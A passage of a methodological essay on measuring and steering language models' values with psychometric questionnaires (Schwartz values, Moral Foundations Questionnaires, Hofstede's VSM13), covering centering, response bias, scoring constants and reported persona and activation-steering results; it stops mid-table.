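As an easy substitute, Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the items as they are but reversing the answer labels on half of them, so that 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". They have not tested this. A preference for high numbers would then raise some answers and lower others. Reversing the labels on every item doesn't help, because the bias still pushes all the answers the same way. Reversing half of them would only catch a preference for certain numbers or positions, since a model that claims to resemble everyone it reads about would do so under either set of labels. Theměthod also requires a model that can follow a reversed scale, which one of the models in Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian study mostly failed to do without a persona.

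### What centering does

Value researchers deal with bias by centering each respondent's scores on that respondent's mean. A respondent who answers 6, 6, 5, 5 and one who answers 4, 4, 3, 3 then get the same profile of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5.

On a questionnaire without reversed items, the response model shows exactly what has gone. The score for value v is θ_v + b, apart from noise, and the average over all the values is θ̄ + b, where θ̄ is the respondent's average level of the values themselves. Subtracting one from the other gives

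(θ_v + b) − (θ̄ + b) = θ_v − θ̄

Centring removes the bias, however large it is. This is an advantage over a personality scale that measures one trait at a time, and it means that Meyer and colleagues' result does not by itself discredit a centred value profile. But centring also removes θ̄, and the centred scores can't be used to work out how much of the discarded average was bias and how much was θ̄.

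Psychologists disagree about what that average means in people. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's argument for removing it, that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values and people use the scale differently. They counter that someone who rates every value low may be less guided by values than other people. In five of their samples, the average corresponded almost perfectly to the largest single source of variation in the ratings, which accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the total, so removing the average could discard a lot of meaningful information.

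Centering removes the overall level of a model's ratings, which can be misleading. In Segerer's study, DeepSeek rated some portraits low on the grounds that an AI has no personal goals. If a model rated every portrait low for that reason, centering would hide the low ratings but keep any small differences between them, and those differences would look like a person's priorities.

Centring also changes the apparent effect of steering. Suppose ten values all score 4, and steering towards achievement raises achievement to 6 without changing the others. The average rises to 4.2, so the centred score for achievement goes from 0 to +1.8 and each of the others goes from 0 to −0.2. A researcher who saw only the centred scores might report that steering had weakened benevolence, when no answer about benevolence had changed. In general, raising one of k values by d lowers the centred score of each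 of the others by d/k. Because this artificial fall is the same for every unchanged value, a larger fall for benevolence than for power would still be informative. Publishing the raw changes alongside the centred ones removes the ambiguity.

Correlations need similar care. Centred scores always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero. If k scores have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of r̄, then

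kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0

and therefore r̄ = −1/(k − 1). This comes to −0.06 for 19 values, −0.11 for ten values and −0.20 for six moral foundations. Centering will make foundations that have nothing to do with each other look mildly opposed.

Centering can have a large effect on human data. Among 327 British psychology students in Borg and Bardi's first sample, every correlation between the ten values was positive before centering, even for pairs that the theory places on opposite sides of the circle. Centering made the maps of the values more circular and improved their fit. This would be expected if centering removes a nuisance that hides the conflicts between values, but the arithmetic also pushes correlations downwards, which helps create the negative ones that a circle requires. A test for the circle in a model is more convincing if the researcher reports results with and without centering.

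### Ceilings, narrow ranges and the alternatives

Centering removes only a uniform shift. The table shows four values, with true scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 on a six-point scale, distorted in three ways. Standardising means centering the scores and then dividing by their standard deviation.

| Distortion | Recorded scores | Centred | Standardised | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 3, 2 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
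| Everything 1 point higher | 6, 5, 4, 3 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Everything 2 points higher, up to the limit of 6 | 6, 6, 5, 4 | +0.75, +0.75, −0.25, −1.25 | +0.90, +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 |
| Half the spread | 4.25, 3.75, 3.25, 2.75 | +0.75, +0.25, −0.25, −0.75 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

None of the methods recovers the original profile once scores have reached the top of the scale, because the difference between the top two values is no longer in the data. Such ceilings are a practical worry with Schwartz's questionnaires. Their scales have more points for similarity than for dissimilarity, because people in his pretests used the similarity side more often. If a model scores 5.7 for caring before steering, steering can raise that score by only 0.3 points.

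Standardising corrects the narrow range in the last row, but the correction is valid only if that range is just a response habit. If steering makes a model's priorities twice as pronounced without changing their relative spacing, the standardised scores won't change. Standardising also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, so a difference of a tenth of a point looks like a stronger priority than any in the undistorted profile.

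Ranking the scores keeps only their order, so their range no longer matters. This is reasonable when the target is itself an order of priorities, but ranking, like rank correlation, ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It also requires a rule for ties.

Forced-choice questions have the respondent pick the more important of two values, or the most and least important from a list, instead of rating each one. A Q-sort, in which respondents distribute statements over a fixed number of places, is also a kind of forced choice. In the Schwartz Value Survey, which combines the two approaches, people first choose their most and least important values, then rate the rest against these. Pure forced choice prevents respondents from rating every value high, but it measures only relative priorities. If the score is the number of times a value is chosen, the total is fixed, so the scores have the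 same built-in negative correlation as centred ones.

Forced choice is also subject to response bias. In Meyer and colleagues' risk tasks, a model could look cautious or bold just by favouring the option with a particular label or position. A researcher comparing caring with power therefore needs to present the pair in both orders. If the model chooses option A both times, it is favouring the label or position, and its answers don't show a preference between the values.

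For most steering work, the best compromise is to use centred ratings and report the raw averages alongside them. Centred ratings keep the size of each priority and work with existing human data, while the raw averages show when a model's ratings cluster at the top of the scale or when it has rejected the whole questionnaire. Forced choice is worth the extra effort when a model rates nearly everything a 5 or a 6.

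### One convention for target, reference sample and model

Whichever method a researcher chooses, they need to use it for the steering target, the reference sample and the model. Published instruments differ in ways that are easy to miss.

Answers to Schwartz's questionnaires can be coded in opposite directions. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-item version with 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all", and scores each value as the average of the raw answers, so a low score means the value is important. Rozen and colleagues gave their models the longer questionnaire with the numbers in the opposite order. Combining the two kinds of data without first subtracting each answer in one set from 7 will steer the model towards the opposite of the target. Centering the scores doesn't fix this, because their signs stay reversed.

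The range can differ too. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, score each foundation from 0 to 30 and give 20.2 as the average care score of politically moderate Americans. Andersen and Dichas score the Norwegian version from 6 to 36, with an average of 26.7. Six of the 6.5 points between these averages arise because the Norwegian version counts answers to each foundation's six items from 1 instead of 0. On that scale, the American average would be 26.2.

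Comparing centred scores also requires that the averages subtracted from them cover the same items. If a researcher centres a person's scores over all 19 values but the model's over only the five relevant to a question, zero means something different in each profile. Some analyses call for raw scores, and the questionnaire's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which.

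A model's score also depends on parts of the prompt that the scoring rules don't cover. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Unsampled Truth* with 13 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters and two personality questionnaires. For each of five personas, they used five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), which gave 625 ways of putting the same item to the same persona. On the main questionnaire, switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by an average of about half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. In most models the instruction and the option symbols mattered more than the wording of the persona or the item.

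Larger models responded more to the persona, but even at 14 billion parameters, the equivalent changes together explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did. Schwager and colleagues point out that their general-purpose personas may have included too little about personality to produce strong effects. A prompt written to raise one value would probably have a stronger effect relative to these changes, and the study did not include large proprietary models. Still, a researcher who switches from numbers to letters between the unsteered and steered tests could mistake the effect of the symbols for the effect of steering. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging answers over many equivalent prompts, but they have not yet checked whether the averaged scores are closer to real people's scores.

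## Which moral foundations can serve as steering coordinates?

Schwartz's values include pleasure, excitement and success, which have little to do with morality. Moral Foundations Theory covers only what people consider right and wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain why moral rules differ so much between cultures while the same themes recur. They argued that people share a few innate moral intuitions, or foundations, and that each culture builds its own rules and virtues on them.

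Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations. In *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) link each one to a problem our ancestors faced: care to protecting children, fairness to forming two-way partnerships, loyalty to holding coalitions together, authority to getting on within hierarchies, and purity to avoiding disease.

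The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) has six items for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone acted unfairly, is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. For the other half, they agree or disagree with statements. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives examples of these statements. "It can never be right to kill a human being" counts towards care, and "Men and women each have different roles to play in society" counts towards authority. Because these opinions are quite specific, a model steered towards traditional gender roles will score higher on authority even if it has become no more respectful of rank.

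Moral foundations theory calls care and fairness the individualizing cluster because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding cluster because they hold groups together. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing cluster, and conservatives score higher on the binding cluster.

### Two kinds of fairness

Atari and colleagues replaced the MFQ-30 with the MFQ-2 in 2023, after three studies of 8,672 people in total. One of their reasons was that "fairness" can mean equal shares or shares in proportion to contribution. The MFQ-2 measures these separately, as equality and proportionality, so it has six foundations, covered by 36 items. It also drops the relevance questions. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them or their opinions.

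| MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 | Example from the MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Care | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Fairness | Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Fairness | Proportionality | "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute." |
| Loyalty | Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
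| Authority | Authority | "We all need to learn from our elders." |
| Purity | Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Suppose a user asks a model how to divide a bonus among a sales team. An egalitarian would split it equally, and someone who believes in rewarding merit would pay the best seller most. Both could strongly agree with the MFQ-30 item that laws should above all ensure fair treatment, because they would interpret "fair treatment" differently. A target of "high fairness" therefore doesn't determine which split the model should recommend.

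The same thing happens if a researcher averages the two MFQ-2 scores. Someone with 4.5 for equality and 2.5 for proportionality gets a fairness score of 3.5, and so does someone with the reverse. In fact every profile that satisfies

equality + proportionality = 7

gets 3.5, from (2, 5) to (5, 2). Those two ends are √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points apart, which is more than the full width of either scale, and a model at either end would count as exactly on target.

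Equality and proportionality are not opposites either. Atari and colleagues point out that people can reward merit while also caring about reducing inequality. A natural way to build a direction for activation steering would be to subtract a model's activations on meritocratic text from its activations on egalitarian text. If that direction worked as intended, it would lower proportionality whenever it raised equality, so it couldn't steer a model toward high scores on both.

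The equality score is also narrower than its name suggests. The theory behind it includes equal treatment, equal say and equal opportunity, but all six items are about money, resources or rewards. Someone who wants equal votes and rights but doesn't mind unequal incomes will score low.

### How many foundations can the questionnaire tell apart?

Atari and colleagues also had statistical reasons for starting again. If five foundations lie behind people's answers, a model with five factors should reproduce the correlations between the items. Five-factor models usually fit better than models with two or three factors, as Zangari and colleagues report for Sweden, but their fit has generally fallen short of the conventional standard. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. In many of those countries,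 the estimated correlation between two factors was above 1. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this suggests that the model had more factors than the answers could separate.

The Norwegian reference sample in Andersen and Dichas shows how close the foundations can be. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61 there, but random error in the answers weakens any correlation. The usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which are 0.62 and 0.64:

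0.61 / √(0.62 × 0.64) ≈ 0.97

The same correction gives correlations of 0.96 between loyalty and authority, 0.93 between authority and purity, and 0.90 between loyalty and purity. Corrected correlations between foundations in different clusters are much lower, such as 0.28 for care and authority. Cronbach's alpha often understates reliability, so the corrected values may be somewhat too high. Even so, in the Norwegian answers the MFQ-30 separates the two clusters far better than the foundations within each cluster.

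Low reliability is a bigger problem when the target is one person's score than when it is a national average. The typical error in a single respondent's score is the standard deviation times √(1 − α), which for care is 4.2 × √0.38 ≈ 2.6 points. The sampling error of the average for all 1,282 respondents is about 0.1 points. Steering a model to within one point of a particular user's care score therefore requires more precision than the questionnaire provides.

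Other researchers have defended the five foundations. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* used a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found support for at least five foundations. But how strongly the items were tied to the foundations differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the others. In the terms used for Schwartz's values, this is configural invariance without metric invariance. So even this favourable result does not justify comparing average scores between the two groups. An earlier comparison of Iranians and Americans had the same problem. A Norwegian target for answers in Norwegian at least keeps the human data within one country.

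Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, argue for more foundations. None of the existing models fitted their first sample of 2,271 people, so they built one with seven foundations and replicated it in further samples, for a total of 11,496 people. Care and fairness stayed as they were, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity separated from sanctity. Above the seven foundations they kept the two clusters and a general factor that may reflect a habit of agreeing with everything. The clusters are consistent with the Norwegian data, but the model divides them into foundations differently from the MFQ-30.

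Andersen and Dichas wrote a persona that was loyal to family and community, while an earlier study of GPT-3 used "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." Both prompts could raise the same loyalty score but produce quite different advice about, say, whether to report a cousin for evading tax. The purity items in the MFQ-2 also mix different concerns, including virginity before marriage, foul language and a preference for natural medicines over chemically identical synthetic ones. A researcher who wants a model to be more reserved about sex probably doesn't want to change its medical advice.

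Morality as cooperation, a rival theory, does not treat purity as a separate category. Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa published a questionnaire for it in 2019. The theory treats moral rules as solutions to problems of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. It also separates duties to family from duties to a wider group, much as Zakharin and Bates do.

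The MFQ-2 addresses some of these criticisms. Atari and colleagues tested it in 19 populations and report good reliability and validity. They also used a method for checking whether the items work equivalently in different groups. In PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the researchers acknowledge one limitation, which is that the participants were educated enough to complete an online survey.

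Proportionality's place is less clear. Abootorabi and colleagues grouped it with the binding foundations when looking for moral foundations in a model's activations. PsyPost reports that conservatives in the MFQ-2 studies rated it higher than liberals did, which fits that grouping. But *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between the two sides. *All Things Being Equal* split a national American sample into two random halves of 1,499 people, and proportionality distinguished conservatives from liberals in only one of them. Equality is the more dependable coordinate for political steering.

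### Liberty is not on either questionnaire

Haidt later suggested liberty, or resistance to domination, as a further foundation. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* lists it with honour and ownership as candidates that some researchers have explored. Neither the MFQ-30 nor the MFQ-2 measures it. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* had to add nine items to the MFQ-30, six on economic and government liberty and three on lifestyle liberty. Combining the two kinds of liberty into one score would repeat the problem with fairness, because a person can favour low taxes but not tolerance of unconventional lives.

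Some papers on language models nevertheless describe the questionnaires as if they contained liberty. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) lists the MFQ-2's dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Its appendix prints all 36 items, with scores for equality and proportionality but none for liberty. The results table uses the correct names, so the mistake doesn't affect the numbers. But anyone who labelled the six scores from the description would have to call either equality or proportionality "liberty". If they chose proportionality, a model that agrees hard workers should earn more might appear to value freedom.

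The abstract of *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) also names liberty as one of the theory's five factors, although the study measures the usual five. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) lists liberty among the theory's foundations but names the MFQ-2 scores correctly. The safest way to label an axis is to read the items that count towards it.

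### From GPT-3 to the Norwegian study

Abdulhai and colleagues published the first results on steering with the MFQ-30. They tried various prompts on a version of GPT-3 and, for each foundation, kept the prompt that raised its score most relative to the others. The prompt for fairness was "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." In psychology, equity traditionally means reward in proportion to contribution, but in recent political usage it often means equal outcomes, so the prompt was ambiguous in the same way as the fairness score. Abdulhai and colleagues found no prompt that raised fairness without also raising care. The best prompt for purity was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which sounds more like authority.

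Abdulhai and colleagues also asked the steered model to donate to a children's charity. It offered an average of $145 under the loyalty prompt, $88 under the care prompt and $93 with no prompt. Telling the model it was politically conservative reduced the average to $24, even though conservatives score high on loyalty. That prompt had also made the model's moral profile less like that of human conservatives than it was with no prompt. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatives.

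Andersen and Dichas tested six more recent open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two specialised in Norwegian. They scored each item as the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each digit. A model that gives all six digits the same probability therefore scores 3.5 on every item and 21 on every foundation, which is within about a point of the Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity.

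The MFQ checks attention with two control items, one that attentive people rate low and one that they rate high. A respondent passes by answering 3 or less to the first and 4 or more to the second, as 92.2 per cent of the Norwegians did. Random answers would pass 25 per cent of the time. On the ordinary scale, three models exceeded the human pass rate and three fell far below it. Even with a Norwegian persona, the failing models passed only 17 to 33 per cent of the time, close to the rate for random answers. *All Things Being Equal* warns that one of the control items may unfairly exclude some human respondents. The exact threshold made no difference for the models, because none scored between 37 and 94 per cent in any condition.

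The three engaged models responded strongly to personas written for the two clusters. The combined difference was 20 to 33 points, or about 10 to 16 points per cluster. The per-cluster difference is large on a scale with a 30-point range, but it is the difference between two steered versions of a model, not between a steered version and the unsteered model.

Giving the models the persona of an ordinary Norwegian also brought them closer to the human average. The table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², which accounts for how Norwegians' scores vary together. The midpoint columns use the average of the profiles from the ordinary and reversed answer scales.

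| Model | Ordinary scale | Reversed scale | Midpoint | Midpoint with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed check | – | 1.81 | 77%* |

*On the ordinary scale only, from 11.59 to 2.69.

Reversing the scale without a persona reduced d² by 48 per cent for Gemma and 51 per cent for Qwen3-14B, so a change unrelated to morality had about as much effect as the persona. Averaging scores from the two scales makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, but it gives the right profile only if the bias is equally strong in both directions, and Andersen and Dichas acknowledge it may not be.

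The remaining distance of about 2 is small by human standards, although they describe it as a gap. Norwegian respondents average a distance of about 5 on this five-foundation measure, and Gemma's midpoint was below that even before steering. If the human scores are roughly normally distributed, only about one Norwegian in six is as close to the average as Gemma was with the persona.

The persona contained no scores, but it described the model's moral outlook as moderate and typical of the Norwegian population. The instruction to be moderate could by itself pull extreme answers towards the middle. Testing a persona with the same moderate outlook but no nationality would show how much the country contributes.

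Münker gave language models short personas for 19 countries and had them answer the MFQ-2. The effect of nationality depended heavily on the model. The country made a statistically significant difference on 34 of the 36 items for Qwen2.5 7B, but on only two for Mistral 7B. A significant difference means that the answers changed with the country, but they may not have moved closer to those of people who live there.

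### Steering with a single pair of sentences

Andersen and Dichas also tried activation steering in its simplest form, building each direction from two opposed sentences and adding it at layer 15 with a strength (α) of 5. These are the results for Gemma on the ordinary scale:

| Direction | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
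| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The loyalty direction raised the authority score more than the loyalty score. The individualizing direction lowered care and fairness and raised all three binding foundations, the opposite of what it was meant to do. On the two larger Qwen models, the loyalty and betrayal directions made all five foundation scores nearly identical.

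The betrayal direction produced the smallest Mahalanobis distance (d²) in the table, which is surprising because steering towards betrayal should not make a model's answers more like those of Norwegians. It flattened the profile, leaving every score between 2.7 and 6.3 points above the human average. Norwegians who score high on one foundation tend to score high on the others, so a general rise adds relatively little to the distance. A researcher who looked only at d² would therefore have judged this the most successful of the four directions.

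The failure is weak evidence about activation steering in general, because Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences per direction and the same layer in every model. They also chose the steering strength using NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check. They suggest that averaging over many pairs might work better.

### How far personas move the scores

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models under 100 different personas, ten times each. They measured two things on the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 5. Susceptibility, S, is how much the answer to a question varies between personas:

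S = average over questions of the standard deviation of the personas' mean answers

Robustness, R, is how little the answer varies when the same persona gets the same question again:

R = 1 / (average standard deviation over repetitions)

Susceptibility was similar across models, from about 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Robustness ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The product of susceptibility and robustness, which compares the effect of the persona with the noise, is about 2.3 for DeepSeek V3 and 81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so personas mattered more than random variation even in the noisiest model. Robustness here covers only repetitions of an identical prompt. It also depends on the temperature setting, and every model would be perfectly robust at a temperature of zero.

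Model family accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in (log) robustness, so Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, where companies differ most. Susceptibility did not differ significantly between families, so they attribute it to the initial training on text. But with 15 models in six families, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

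Without a persona, the models averaged 4.1 for care and 4.4 for fairness, while politically moderate Americans averaged about 3.4 for both in Graham and colleagues' data. The models scored slightly lower than these Americans on the binding foundations. Their care and fairness scores are already high and have little room to rise, which may be why personas changed answers about care less than answers overall (an average susceptibility of 0.63, compared with 0.78 for the whole questionnaire).

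Personas could also separate foundations that usually go together in people. One of the 100 raised the models' average loyalty score from 2.5 to 4.7 but raised authority only from 2.6 to 3.2. Costa and colleagues picked it out because its effect was unusually large, so it is not a typical case. Models may be easier to steer along separate foundations than the human correlations suggest, but this persona's profile, with very high loyalty and only moderate respect for authority, would be unusual among Norwegians.

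## Can a model be steered to a country with World Values Survey items or Hofstede's dimensions?

Andersen and Dichas steered models towards the average Norwegian on a questionnaire designed for individuals. The best-known instruments designed to compare countries are the World Values Survey, which polls adults in more than 100 societies, and the Values Survey Module of the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede. Both give each country a set of coordinates that describe its whole population. A steered model is closer to a single respondent, so these coordinates may not work directly as targets for a model that should answer like a Chinese person or an American.

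### Two axes from ten questions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the World Values Survey in a map of countries. The map's two axes come from ten questions.

| Axis | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God, qualities children should learn, abortion, national pride, respect for authority |
| Survival to self-expression | Security or self-expression as a priority, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, trust in other people |

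To place a respondent, a researcher standardises each answer x by subtracting the average answer μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated answers, supplies a weight w for each question. The score on an axis is then

score = Σ w(x − μ)/σ

and a country's coordinate is the average score of its respondents. A model belongs on the same map only if the researcher keeps the human values of μ, σ and w. A new factor analysis of models' answers would give different weights, and so a different axis under the same name.

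### Averages that describe nobody

Inglehart's axes show up much more clearly in national averages than in individual answers. Patterns between countries can even be the opposite of patterns between people, as in this invented example with two people per country. Each pair of numbers gives one person's answers to two questions.

| Country | First person | Second person | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
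| A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The national averages on the two questions have a correlation of +1, so a researcher comparing countries would combine the questions into one axis. Within each country, people who score higher on one question score lower on the other, with a correlation of −1. Nobody gives their country's average answers, so a model that answers 4 and 4 matches country C's averages exactly but resembles no one who lives there. Answers of 3 and 5 would be plausible for a resident of country C, but a model that gives them misses the country's averages.

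Hofstede's indices are also meant for countries. The rules of use in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* restrict the questionnaire to comparing samples that come from two or more societies and match in everything but culture. They rule out comparing individuals or studying a single group. People can calculate their own scores, but the company warns that these "do not reveal your culture".

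### Six indices from 24 questions

The current version, the VSM13, has 24 questions, four for each index, and each question has five possible answers. In the formulas below, m07 is a sample's average answer to question 7, and each formula adds a constant, C.

| Index | What a high score means | Formula, before adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept that power is unequal | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) |
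| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) |
| Masculinity | Men should be tough and women modest and tender | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by unknown or ambiguous situations | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and preparing for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) |
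| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life freely | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) |

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) measures power distance with four questions. Respondents rate how important it would be in an ideal job to have a boss who consults them (question 7) and a boss they can respect (question 2), from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". They also rate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (question 20), from 1 for never to 5 for always, and whether organisations should at all cost avoid giving anyone two bosses (question 23), from 1 for strongly agree to 5 for strongly disagree.

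Suppose the average answers to questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2, 2, 3 and 2, and C is 15. The index is

35(2 − 2) + 25(3 − 2) + 15 = 40

which is the published score for the United States. If the answer to question 7 changes from 2 to 3, so that being consulted is moderately instead of very important, the index rises to 75. China's published score is 80.

A model that gives the same answer every time can only move in whole steps, so changing one answer by one step shifts its power distance score by 25 or 35 points. The average answer of a thousand people hardly ever moves that far. A single respondent's score can lie anywhere from 240 points below C to 240 above it, while published country scores fall roughly between 0 and 100. According to Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension data matrix*, Malaysia and Slovakia originally scored 104 for power distance, but the company trimmed both scores to 100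 in 2014 for researchers who wanted a tidy scale.

One advantage of the formulas for testing models is that they subtract one answer from another, so a tendency to choose high numbers cancels out if it affects all the questions equally. But a tendency to agree does not cancel out, because it pushes question 20 up towards "always" and question 23 down towards "strongly agree". If it moves each answer by one step, it adds 50 points to power distance.

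### How the constant can create a match

The constant C shifts every sample's index by the same amount. Researchers can use it to keep scores between 0 and 100 or to align new data with Hofstede's old data. Aligning the data makes sense in a study of many countries, because C doesn't change the differences between them. But with only one sample and one target, researchers can always choose a C that produces a perfect match, whatever the model answered. If the model's answers give 5 before C is added and the target is 40, they can set C to 35.

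*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) trained versions of GPT-3.5 for eight cultures, including Arabic, German and Korean. The researchers started with 4,100 survey questions and typical answers from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They had two copies of a model play people from different cultures and discuss each question, then turned the dialogues into 41,000 training examples. On the VSM13, the trained models came much closer to Hofstede's scores than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

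Li and colleagues describe selecting a "proper" C and anchoring the answers to Hofstede's old dataset. If they used the same C for every culture and model on a given index, the improvement still means training brought the differences between cultures closer to Hofstede's. But much of the match could come from C if they fitted it separately for each culture. The paper's formula for masculinity also has 25 where the formula above has a second 35, so its masculinity scores may not be comparable with those of other studies.

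They also used the VSM13 to test people. Twenty-four participants each learned about a culture by talking to a model, and the researchers then measured how far the participants' answers were from that culture's scores. The average distance was 176 for those who had talked to the trained models and 216 for those who had talked to GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the trained models taught better, because only two people studied each culture with each kind of model, and changing one answer moves a single person's index by at least 25 points.

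### Steering towards the United States and China

Earlier studies mostly found that models answered Hofstede's questions like Americans. Cao and others (2023), cited by Li and colleagues, found that ChatGPT matched American culture well but adapted poorly to other cultures, especially when prompted in English.

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested whether prompts could change this. They gave the VSM13 to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in simplified Chinese. The persona prompt described an average person, an average person from the United States or an average person from China. They ran the questionnaire 20 times for each of the 36 combinations of model, language and persona, using a high temperature to make the answers vary.

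Luther and Brown then added up the gaps between a model's six indices and a country's. They called a total of up to 90 points (15 per index) a strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 a soft one. The table gives the average total for the six models.

| Target | Language | No country in the persona | Target country in the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 109.1 | 113.7 |
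| United States | Chinese | 144.6 | 142.5 |
| China | English | 225.0 | 158.0 |
| China | Chinese | 190.9 | 176.5 |

The Chinese persona in English reduced the distance to China by 30 per cent, by far the largest effect of any persona. Switching to Chinese without naming a country reduced it by 15 per cent. The American persona made little difference, partly because most models already scored close to the United States in English.

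A respondent who chose the same number for every question would score C on every index, because all the differences would be zero. With Luther and Brown's constants, this respondent would be 187 points from the United States and 192 from China. On average, the models that answered in Chinese without being given a country were about as far from China as this respondent.

Results also varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1 was the only one to reach a strong alignment with China, at 89.25 points, when answering in Chinese with no country in the persona. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the United States of all 36 combinations, at 63.25 points, when answering in Chinese as a person from China. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so having an American developer does not fully explain why these models score like Americans.

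"Soft alignment" is a loose standard. The published scores of the two countries are 236 points apart, so a profile exactly halfway between them would be 118 points from each and count as softly aligned with both. GPT-4o with the Chinese persona in English had moved only to about the middle, 114.75 points from China and 129.75 from the United States, but Luther and Brown count this as a soft alignment with China.

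The labels also depend on which models are in the study. Luther and Brown chose each C so that the midpoint of their own results' range was 50. This avoids fitting the models to the target countries, but adding or removing one model can change every other model's scores. GPT-4.1 had the highest power distance and the lowest uncertainty avoidance. Without it, the same rule would raise every other model's power distance by 7.25 points and lower its uncertainty avoidance by 7.5. GPT-4o's distance from the United States in English would grow from 86.5 to 94.75, and its label would change from strong alignment to soft even though its answers were the same.

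### Differences are a better test

Comparing two personas on the same model removes C and is closer to how Hofstede meant the questionnaire to be used. In a 2013 note, he wrote that studies of new populations can't be expected to reproduce his country scores but usually do reproduce the differences between countries. The table shows each model's American-persona scores minus its Chinese-persona scores, using Luther and Brown's English results and rounded to whole points.

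| | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | −40 | +71 | −4 | +16 | −61 | +44 |
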